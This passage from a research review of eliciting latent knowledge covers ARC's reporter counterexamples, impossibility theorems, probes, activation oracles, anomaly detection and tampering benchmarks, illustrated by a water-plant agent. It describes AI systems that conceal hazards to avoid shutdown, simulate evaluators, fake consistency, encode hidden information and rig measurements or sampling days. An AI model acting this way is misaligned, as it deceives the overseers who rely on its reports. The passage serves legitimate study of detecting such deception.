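AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. But training a network to predict something may take much less computing power than training one that can explain it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of predicting how a protein folds, which may take far less computation than explaining why it folds that way. With limited computing power, even people with excellent assistants might understand less than the predictor does. The reporter could then learn to simulate the best-informed people available and make the same mistakes.

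A reporter that simulated a chemist might be good enough for the lead, because it would report the lead if a chemist with plenty of time could infer its presence from the readings. The counterexample matters for hazards that even such a chemist couldn't detect.

#### Penalties on complexity and computation

Another idea is to penalize complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, whereas a direct translator only needs something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. If the translator is simpler, the penalty would favor it.

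But the dictionary can grow with the predictor, while the model of human thinking stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three rules. They imagine people there who see only the total number of live cells in each large block of the grid. These people think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move, while the predictor tracks every cell. To find an object, the direct translator has to store the object's full pattern of cells, so the translator grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The rules that people use for the object's behavior grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, simulating people is simpler than translating directly, so the penalty favors the wrong reporter.

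Penalizing computing time runs into a similar problem. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, but it may have to search through a huge number of internal variables to find an answer. If a person could answer the training questions without much thought, simulating the person would be faster. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones. Developers might be able to choose training questions that require so much reasoning that looking up the predictor's answer is faster, though nobody has shown how to guarantee this.

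#### Consistency checks

A human simulator considers each case separately, so its answers might form strange patterns across many cases. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, the vault's AI sometimes accesses the same memory location repeatedly. This corrupts the camera feed 49% of the time, though people think it is harmless. Independently, the AI stops the thief 1% of the time. The camera therefore shows a safe diamond in about half of these cases.

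People can see the memory access but don't know what it does. They think that tampering and a successful defense each have a 1% chance, so when the diamond looks safe, they consider the two explanations equally likely. Across all the cases, the reporters would give these answers:

| | Chance of tampering | Chance that the diamond is safe | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | Independent |
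| Human simulator | About 25% | About 25% | Almost never both |

If the two events were independent, the human simulator should report both in about 6% of cases (0.25 × 0.25). Instead, it reports them as alternatives, because a person who accepts one explanation no longer needs the other. Developers could penalize reporters for such patterns without knowing what happened in any individual case.

A bad reporter could learn to look consistent. It could start with the answers a person would give, work out which patterns would raise suspicion, and adjust its answers to remove them. To do this, it would need to know where people's beliefs about the world are wrong, but it might not need the whole predictor to find out. If the predictor were a trillion times as large as the human model, a model only twice as large as the human one might reveal enough of the errors. Faking consistency could then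 take less computation than translating honestly.

Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive and think that some consistency check may well give honest reporters a large advantage. Like the counterexamples about complexity and computing time, the argument depends on a predictor so large or so strange that simulating people is easier than translating its concepts. Whether this is true of a plant agent depends on how the agent represents the plant.

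### Concepts that do not match

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues reach this problem through a proposal called imitative generalization. Developers would search for the change in beliefs that would help people predict best, and people would adopt it and label the training data accordingly. But the most accurate model of the vault might have no part that corresponds to a diamond. People who adopted it could predict the video perfectly without knowing how to tell whether the diamond was there.

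An AI might describe a room entirely in terms of atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues doubt that mismatches will be this neat, and worry more about models that do part of their thinking in ways people wouldn't recognize as concepts. They note that even now, researchers can identify only some of the structures inside large language models.

Even a clear mismatch between an AI's concepts and people's makes it hard to say what an honest answer is. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause the flu, but the people questioning it think miasma, or bad air, does. Ten people fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say yes if the guests had infected one another, because people use the word for whatever causes such outbreaks, and no if someone had poisoned them, even though the outbreak would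 look the same.

They mostly set such borderline cases aside and focus on what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting correct answers to questions that people already understand. "Is there lead in the water?" is a good question of this kind because a laboratory test would settle it. "Is anything the agent is doing dangerous?" is much less precise, so the operator would do better to ask several specific questions, such as whether the current dosing schedule is dissolving metal from the pipes.

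Narrow elicitation also has a limit that better translation would not remove. Christiano and colleagues accept that an AI may attribute an event to chance when its real cause is beyond human understanding. If the plant agent noticed a harmful substance forming that chemists had no concept of, an honest reporter might be unable to report it.

### The prize contest

In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center, where the three authors wrote the report, then asked the public for ideas. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle all known counterexamples.

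The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals in early 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that a proposal survived the counterexamples listed so far, not that it solved the problem. The center described new counterexamples to the winning ideas.

Varma and Kumar, working with Victoria Krakovna, proposed making the predictor rely on the reporter's answers. A human simulator would leave out information that the predictor needed, so the predictions would get worse. Proposals of this kind were the most common among the winners. But the reporter could pass the information the predictor needed in code. If people couldn't check what was happening on the far side of the moon, for instance, the reporter could encode the information in false answers about the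 moon.

Another winning idea was to train a series of increasingly capable predictors and change the reporter only slightly each time. The first reporter would probably be honest, because simple predictors are easy to translate. Keeping it honest after that should take smaller changes than turning it into a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center says this resembles a common view among machine learning researchers that a system that becomes honest early in training will stay honest.

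The counterexample is a predictor that starts using a completely new model of the world alongside its old one. To stay honest, the reporter would have to learn a second translation all at once, and simulating people might be easier. The reporter could end up doing both, for example by answering honestly about the plant's pumps, which the agent has always represented in the same way, and simulating the operator on questions about water chemistry.

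Most of the submissions explored approaches the organization had already considered. It later reported that its work on the problem had turned to formalizing the presumption of independence, the assumption that two things are unrelated unless there is a reason to connect them.

### What feedback cannot guarantee

The counterexamples defeat particular methods, but in 2026 Friedl and colleagues proved that the same weakness affects a whole class of training methods. In one of their examples, an agent judges whether computer code is correct and earns one point whenever its answer matches a human engineer's. Later, the agent has to judge code with errors too subtle for the engineer to find.

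They define an evaluation simulator as an agent that gives the answer its evaluator would believe. It is the same as a human simulator, except that the evaluator can be any grading system, including another AI. An honest agent, as before, gives the answer it considers most probable. They also define a robustly capable agent as one that earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation in a given set.

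#### Learnable mistakes

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators that make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it has to be an evaluation simulator to earn the most reward.

Suppose the engineer nearly always overlooks a certain kind of error. The agent is 95% sure that a piece of code contains one, and 98% sure that the engineer will mark the code as correct. On average, the agent earns 0.02 points for calling the code incorrect and 0.98 for calling it correct.

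Random mistakes needn't have this effect. If the engineer knows the right answer but ticks the wrong box one time in twenty, the chance that they mark this code as incorrect is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

so the honest answer still earns more. A small number of careless errors in the plant's training data might therefore do little harm, while a consistent blind spot, such as never noticing lead, would teach the agent to copy it.

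#### Perfect feedback

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator then earn the same reward on the training examples. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know it could produce any of them, it could produce the evaluation simulator.

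In the code example, the engineer grades only programs that they can judge correctly. The rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would think" therefore produce the same answers throughout training. They produce different answers only when the agent meets the subtle errors, after the grading is over.

#### The assumptions

Both theorems assume that:

- the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and every question refers unambiguously to one of them;
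- the agent is not mistaken about what it directly observes;
- the reward depends only on things the developers can observe, and the agent earns it by matching the evaluator's best guess, which comes from an accurate model of the world.

The first assumption removes the problem of mismatched concepts, and the last is generous to the evaluator, as Friedl and colleagues acknowledge. Honest training would presumably be harder if the agent thought in unfamiliar concepts or the evaluator had false beliefs about chemistry.

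Theorem 5.1 applies to almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward that meet two further conditions. The best policy must depend on the circumstances, and the agent's answer must not affect anything else that influences its reward. The second condition holds if developers train the plant agent by asking it about old records. It fails if a report of lead shuts the agent down during training and so changes how much reward it can earn. The theorem doesn't directly cover that case, in which the incentives to influence shutdown by misreporting could also arise.

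Instead of these two conditions, Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator is right in all the training situations and wrong in at least one other, and that the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations.

#### What remains possible

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves less than its title suggests. Theorem 5.2 shows that a method that chooses only by capability can't guarantee an honest agent, though it may still produce one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a method is to produce an evaluation simulator instead.

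Real training methods are also more likely to produce some policies than others that earn the same reward. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler rules first, and experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's mistakes. If honesty were the simpler rule, ordinary training might produce it. But honesty might not be simpler, as the Game of Life example illustrates, and the paper notes that some systematic errors, such as agreeing too readily with the user, survive training.

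Developers could try to make training favor honest reporters over equally capable dishonest ones, for example by penalizing complexity, computing time or inconsistency. The counterexamples show that these penalties can fail, but the theorems don't rule out every approach of this kind.

Developers could also distinguish an honest agent from an evaluation simulator by looking inside the model. The two give the same answers in training but arrive at them differently, and the difference may be visible in their activations. If developers could tell from the activations which answer the agent believed, they could reward it for giving that answer, or read the belief directly and ignore what the agent says. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from such methods as a direction for future work.

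### Training on descriptions of the evaluator

Harris and colleagues propose Evaluation-Conditioned Training, which tries to use the model's tendency to simulate evaluators. Developers attach a description of the evaluator, including its faults, to every training example. When they deploy the model, they describe an ideal evaluator instead. If the model has learned to satisfy whatever evaluator is described, it should give the answers that an ideal one would approve.

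In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on political writing, with each example labeled by its progressive or conservative slant. The model was then asked for writing that would satisfy an unbiased evaluator, a label it had not seen in training. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same writing without labels. A control with randomly shuffled labels scored 49.4%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

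The original model, without any of this training, scored 82.0%. The labels therefore undid some of the damage from biased training but didn't make the model better than it was before. Harris and colleagues warn that the scores may be inflated because related Claude models wrote the training examples and graded the results.

The other experiment is closer to a hazard report because its answers are either right or wrong. Qwen2.5 7B was asked whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Each training example came with a "suggestibility" level between 33% and 100%, which determined how much reward the model got for agreeing with a wrong answer. In deployment, the researchers set the level to 0%.

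| Training | Wrong answers the model accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Results varied widely between runs, which the average does not show. In six of the nine runs with correct labels, the model learned to respond strongly to the label. In the other three, it kept the original model's tendency to agree with the user.

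The setup also made the task easier than it might appear. The model earned 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with one, depending on the label. Honesty earned more when the label was below about 67%, which was the case in about half of the training examples. The model therefore had to continue a trend in its training data rather than discover honesty from feedback that always rewarded agreement. A model without labels earned an average of 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer, the same as for correcting it, so its training didn't favor honesty.

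Theorem 5.2 helps show what the method can and can't achieve. Two policies could both learn to use the labels perfectly, but in different ways. One gives the answer that the described evaluator would approve, while the other infers from the description which real grading process is in use and gives the answer that process would reward. Both earn the same reward in training, where every description matches a real grading process, but they can differ when the description is of an ideal evaluator that doesn't exist.

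Harris and colleagues discuss this possibility. They expect models to take hypothetical descriptions somewhat seriously, because a description is often the best information available about the evaluator, but they say they are uncertain. Their method therefore makes honest answers more likely if models read descriptions this way, but guarantees nothing if they don't.

The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in the 2022 contest. Some entrants proposed training a model on the judgments of a series of increasingly careful evaluators, numbered so that the model could tell them apart, and then asking it for the judgment of an evaluator much later in the series. The organization objected that the model would probably learn how the training data was generated, and would behave badly when given a number that the process could never have produced.

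In the arithmetic experiment, researchers could check that the 0% label worked because they knew the sums. At the plant, the developers could ask for the answer that would satisfy an evaluator who knows everything about the water. The agent might then report the lead, or it might infer that the real evaluator is an operator who can't measure lead, and might send the usual all-clear. The developers couldn't tell from an all-clear whether they had trained the agent to report lead or to satisfy the operator.

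### Hazards the operator cannot check

Suppose the plant's developers have ten years of records of pump failures, chlorine levels and leaks, all labeled correctly by the operator, and the agent answers every question about them correctly. These answers are consistent with an honest agent, an agent that says what the operator would believe, and a shutdown-averse agent that conceals only hazards nobody else can detect. When the water contains lead that only the agent can detect, the honest agent reports it and the other two don't. But the operator can't identify the agent from an all-clear, because the honest agent also gives one when the water is clean.

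The operator could make lead observable by sending samples to a laboratory. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. With enough laboratory results, developers could reward correct answers about lead, including in weeks when the plant's readings looked normal. An agent that simulated an operator without a laboratory would then get bad grades.

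The agent could still get perfect grades by predicting the laboratory's result. This would be nearly as good as honesty about the lead itself, as long as the samples reflected what people were drinking. But if the planner found a dosing schedule that kept lead low only on sampling days, the agent could predict a clean test and report clean water while lead reached the taps for the rest of the week. And if the laboratory tested only for lead, arsenic and nitrates, it would not detect a harmful by-product of a new additive. For hazards like these, the developers have no correct answers to reward, and the operator needs other evidence of what the agent believes.

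## Reading what a model knows from its internal states

If an agent has worked out that there is lead in the water, its activations must carry some trace of this, whatever it writes in the morning report. Researchers have developed several ways to look for such traces. They all face a version of the problem with the two reporters, because a method might detect what the agent believes or something else that matches those beliefs in every case people can check.

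### Linear probes

The simplest tool is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in a model's activations by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training the probe sets these weights and leaves the model unchanged.

To train one at the plant, developers would give the agent statements that the operator has already checked, each with that day's readings, and record the activations at one layer. Real layers have thousands of activations, but suppose this one has two.

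| Statement | Activations | Operator's label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 3 has failed | (3.2, 0.8) | True | 5.6 |
| Valve 9 is leaking | (2.8, 1.2) | True | 4.4 |
| The chlorine is too high | (1.2, 2.2) | False | 0.2 |
| Pump 5 has failed | (0.8, 1.8) | False | −0.2 |

The true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the weights (2, −1), so the score is twice the first number minus the second. True statements score 5 on average and false ones 0, so the threshold is 2.5, halfway between them.

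One morning the agent reports no hazard. The developers give it the statement "There is lead in the water" and record activations of (2.6, 1.2). The score is 2 × 2.6 − 1.2 = 4.0, well above the threshold, so the probe classifies the statement as one the agent treats as true. This would be evidence that the agent is concealing a hazard. If the agent had instead reported lead and the score were low, that would be evidence of a false alarm.

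This way of choosing weights is called difference-in-means. A common alternative, logistic regression, turns the score into a probability and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

Both need labels, and both assume that the model stores truth along a single direction in its activations, and that this direction is the same for statements about lead as for statements about pumps. A probe would fail if it had learned something narrower, such as whether a machine is broken. Suppose a laboratory found lead in the water, and the dosing records showed that the agent had been treating the water for lead without reporting it. If the probe gave the statement about lead a low score that week, it missed something the agent knew.

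### Searching for truth without labels

People can label only what they can check, and a probe trained on labels that contain mistakes may learn to repeat them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

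The method has four steps:

1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last.
4. Find weights that turn the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is true, so as to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

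[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalizes probabilities near 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these steps uses correct answers. However, the loss stays the same if "true" and "false" swap places, so the method sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing some correct answers.

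Across ten sets of questions and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In a test closer to the case of a misreporting agent, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to lead the models into answering wrongly too. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy on that model's activations stayed at about 83%. The misleading questions had little effect on most of the other models, so those results provided little evidence either way.

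A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy these constraints by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question instead of truth, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, its loss is exactly zero.

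At the plant, one such property is whether the operator would answer yes. An operator who thinks the water is clean rejects "there is lead" and accepts "there is no lead", and these answers are consistent. A probe that read the operator's opinion would therefore satisfy the constraints as well as one that read the agent's, and it would make the same mistakes as a human simulator.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that the search will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by searching for probes that could tell whether a movie review was positive. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With the model Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes instead detected perfectly which word had been added. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and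 the probes predicted her opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

Simpler methods that use the same paired statements without the two-term loss gave similar results, which suggests that the search picks up whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove distracting features before searching. This may help with irrelevant words such as "banana", but Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to still have trouble telling a model's own knowledge from that of someone it is simulating.

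### Models that make mistakes on cue

Other researchers kept the labels and tested how far a probe trained on checkable questions could be trusted on other questions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. For example, when an addition problem mentions Bob, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it agrees that 31 + 24 = 65 and denies that it is 55. The researchers trained 96 of these models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve sets of questions.

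They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and used them on Bob's. With Alice, the model is always trained to give the correct answer, so a probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model will give. With Bob, these differ where Bob is wrong, so a probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would repeat his errors, while one that had learned to detect the correct answer would contradict them.

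Mallen and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best probes, which used logistic regression on paired statements, closed 89% of the AUROC gap between Bob's untruthful answers and Alice's correct ones.

The test most relevant to hazard reports also made the questions harder. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and a probe could be expected to score at most 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the first score to the second.

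| Method | Training questions | Share of the gap closed on Bob's hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on paired statements | Alice's easiest, with labels | 75% |
| Difference-in-means on paired statements | Alice's easiest, with labels | 72% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easiest | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions | 15% |

In the last row, contrast-consistent search did much worse when developers trained it on questions that nobody can answer. This weakens the case for unlabeled methods, whose main attraction is that developers can train them on such questions.

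The plant's developers are in a similar position to the researchers. They would train the probe on problems like pump failures and leaks, which the operator can check and the agent has reported correctly. These correspond to Alice's easy questions. The developers would then rely on the probe to detect lead in a week when the agent conceals it, which corresponds to Bob's hard questions. Neither the operator nor the agent's report can confirm the probe's reading in that case.

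Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to write instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on its training questions as at the best layer. The plant's developers could apply this rule too, since it doesn't require any answers about lead.

Probes may work less well at the plant. Each probe was trained and tested within one subject, for example on easy sums and then hard ones, whereas the plant's probe would have to transfer from pumps to water chemistry. Bob's errors also follow simple rules and have no purpose. An agent that conceals lead to avoid shutdown may represent the lead differently from a model that has only learned to make errors. Researchers have since tested probes on models that lie deliberately.

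### Asking questions about activations

Developers have to train a separate probe for each question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. At the plant, the operator could ask such an oracle, "Does the agent think there is lead in the water?"

The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a row of placeholders followed by a question in ordinary English. Just after the oracle's second layer, software adds one recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder, scaled to the same size. Further training, on about a million examples, teaches the oracle to use this extra input. The examples cover three tasks:

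- answering questions about instructions the other model was following, such as what tone it had to take;
- answering yes-or-no questions about a text the other model had read, including "Is this statement true?";
- predicting the words that came just before or after the recorded activations.

The last task needs no labels, since any text supplies the answers. The other two do need them.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that concealed information. Some of these models had learned to give hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states. It also did better on models that followed coded instructions without revealing them, scoring 59% against 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best existing method of any kind on three of four tasks.

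In another test, the researchers taught models facts about imaginary people and gave each model's oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. These scores are low, but the oracles can't have found the facts in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong without indicating uncertainty.

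#### How an oracle could become a human simulator

The labels for "Is this statement true?" come from people, so they can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. An oracle could also end up simulating people in two more specific ways.

An oracle can reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this text inversion, and the oracle's training encourages it because much of that training consists of predicting nearby words. At the plant, the oracle would recover several hundred normal readings from the agent's activations and conclude, as the operator would, that the water was clean. An oracle can also ignore the activations and answer from general knowledge, because it is a language model itself.

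In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a model puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact. They arranged for the model to write exactly the same words at certain points in both cases, so that only its internal state could differ. When they asked an activation oracle whether the model was missing information, it gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. In experiments on models that lie about topics censored in China, the oracle did at least as well without any activations as with them.

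The plant's developers could run a similar check. In one run, they could tell the agent that a laboratory had found lead, then keep everything after that the same as in an ordinary run. They would give the oracle activations only from the part that is the same in both runs. If the oracle's answers didn't differ between the runs, it wouldn't be reading what the agent knew. If they did, it would have passed only an easy version of the test, because the agent was told about the lead in words.

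In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to train oracles not to rely on text inversion. They split a model's chain of thought in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. Their oracles gave more specific answers and invented fewer details, but still invented them often.

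Bauer and colleagues also found that repeating a question helps. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were right. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, about a fifth of the total, 94.3% were right. Repetition is an easy way to screen out guesses, but it wouldn't expose a human simulator, which could give the same wrong answer about the lead all ten times.

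#### Blind spots and alternatives

An oracle may also be unable to report a flaw already in the model it was trained from. In 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on submarines. Each oracle was poor at detecting its own model's fixation but could detect the other's. The researchers suggest that an oracle learns to ignore anything that is present throughout its training but never part of the right answer.

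Lead is present only some of the time, so it might not fall into this blind spot, but an aversion to shutdown could. If the plant agent had acquired that aversion before the developers built the oracle, the oracle might treat it as part of the background. The models in these experiments were small and displayed their fixations strongly, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as a worst case.

The operator can already read everything the agent writes, so an oracle is useful only if it reveals more. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this on unplanned behavior, such as odd coding mistakes. They asked AI agents to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change what a model did. Agents with an activation oracle, or with either of two other tools for reading activations, did no better than agents with only the transcript. This is discouraging,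 but the questions were about causes. An oracle might still detect that the plant agent believed there was lead, even if it couldn't explain why the agent left something out.

One of the other tools was the natural language autoencoder, a newer method from Anthropic. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, so training rewards descriptions that preserve information. This requires no labeled answers, which removes one way that training could produce a human simulator. In tests reported in Transformer Circuits Thread, AI agents with this tool were better at finding the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behavior. But a description that mentions lead may not show whether the agent believed lead was present or was only considering the possibility.

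### Flagging unusual reasons for an answer

In mechanistic anomaly detection, developers record what happens inside a model when it gives answers they trust, then flag any later answer that seems to come about in a different way. The method doesn't try to read the model's beliefs, so the operator would learn that this week's all-clear seemed to come about differently from the others, but not what the agent knew about the water.

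Mallen and colleagues tried this on their quirky models. They collected the scores of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions and worked out how those scores normally vary together. They then measured how far the scores for each new answer were from that pattern.

Suppose there are only two layers, a middle one and a late one. Their scores average 0, typically vary by 1 in either direction, and nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. For scores x and y, the distance from normal is

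√[(x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19]

If both scores are 1, the distance is about 1.0, which is unremarkable. If the middle layer scores 1 and the late layer −1, the distance is about 4.5, even though neither score is unusual alone. An agent that recognized the lead in its middle layers but suppressed that information in its late ones might produce the second pattern.

The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without having seen any of Bob's answers. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tried many kinds of detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some did very well on certain tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think the technique may be useful in low-stakes settings but needs to improve before anyone relies on it in high-stakes ones.

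The method needs no examples of lies, but it does need a set of answers that developers trust, and Mallen and colleagues' detector also used probes, most of which needed labels. The method assumes that honest and false reports come about in different ways. That is plausible for an agent that is normally honest and makes an exception for lead. But if the agent has always reported what the operator would conclude from the readings, it is doing the same thing when it leaves out the lead as it does in all other weeks, so there is no anomaly to detect.

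Honest reports can also be unusual, and the first report of a new kind of pump failure may look stranger to the detector than a practiced lie. Developers could measure both problems in a simulated plant by counting the planted lies the detector misses and the honest reports of unfamiliar faults it flags.

### When the instruments have been fooled

Some false reports begin with measurements that the AI system has made misleading. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four tests of whether developers can detect this. One turns the diamond-in-the-vault example into short computer programs where a protector and a robber each change the vault's contents. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something shiny enough, whether it contains something hard enough, and whether the printed list of contents includes a diamond.

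Usually all three measurements come out positive because the diamond is there. In a fake positive, the robber has taken it and left an equally hard rock, and other code has rigged the shine measurement and the printed list. The developers get 5,000 simple programs in which they can trust the measurements and 20,000 that are more complicated, in which they can't. About a tenth of the more complicated programs are fake positives, but the developers don't know which.

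Roger and colleagues trained models to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of tampering in the models' activations. One of their techniques uses failed tampering attempts. If the robber fools only two of the three measurements, the disagreement shows that something is wrong. Developers can train a probe to recognize the model's activations in these cases, then use it to check for tampering when all three measurements agree.

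This probe did much better than simple methods on the vault programs. It was also the best technique on a set of stories about AI systems deceiving auditors, though it was far from perfect there. On a more realistic task, judging whether a program that had passed its tests was correct, none of the techniques improved much on simple methods.

Developers need several measurements and some tampering that fails, but they don't need to know whether the diamond was there in the complicated cases. The plant agent might keep lead low on days when the laboratory takes samples but fail to account for a test strip inside one of the pipes, and the mismatch would give developers an example to learn from. If the agent never made such a mistake, they would have no examples. It's also uncertain how well the results apply to tampering by a capable AI, because the researchers set up the tampering in these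 tests themselves.

### Explaining why a model's answers are accurate

The Alignment Research Center, which posed the original problem, wants to explain how a network produces its behavior and use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations. It hoped this would also make anomaly detection rigorous, since developers who knew why a model normally does well could notice when it did well for a different reason. According to the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned that hope into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the work has mostly been set aside for now.

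Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center has concentrated on a narrower goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than running it on random inputs allows. Sampling can miss rare behavior, so if an agent conceals a hazard once in a million reports, developers could run thousands of tests without seeing it happen. An estimate of how often it happens, based on the network's weights, wouldn't require developers to have seen a case.

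Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for a simple kind of network. Their method starts with a statistical description of all the possible inputs and works out how each layer changes that description, without running any input through the network. It tracks averages, how pairs of values vary together and, for greater precision, more complicated relationships. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

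These networks had random weights and random inputs, so they had learned nothing and contained no knowledge to find. Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he rejoined the organization as its director, describes two hypotheses that, if true, would allow the work to extend to models like the plant agent. The first is that every regular pattern in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern, so that a search like the one that trains a network could also explain it. He thinks this is less likely than not, and gives the organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete.

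If the approach did succeed, developers could ask why the agent's reports on pumps and leaks are accurate. The agent might be reporting what it has worked out, reporting what the operator would conclude, or telling the truth only while it thinks it is in training. Each explanation predicts something different about how the agent would report on lead, and developers could learn which was right without any labels for lead and before any lead had reached the water. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

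## Getting the model itself to disclose what it knows

An operator who suspects the agent has left something out can also try to get it to disclose this. A direct question may just produce another denial. But models learn to deny things in particular circumstances, such as when answering a user in their usual role, and the denials may stop when the circumstances change. Researchers have tried changing how they ask, and have also trained models to confess afterwards.

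### Models with a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they know it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word.
- Another obeys an instruction that appears in its prompt in code, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal the instruction.
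- A third gives advice that suits a woman (or, in another version, a man) and says it doesn't know the user's gender.

The researchers first checked that each model really used its secret. This was worthwhile because models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say (Cooney, Africa and Irving, *Did you lie?*).

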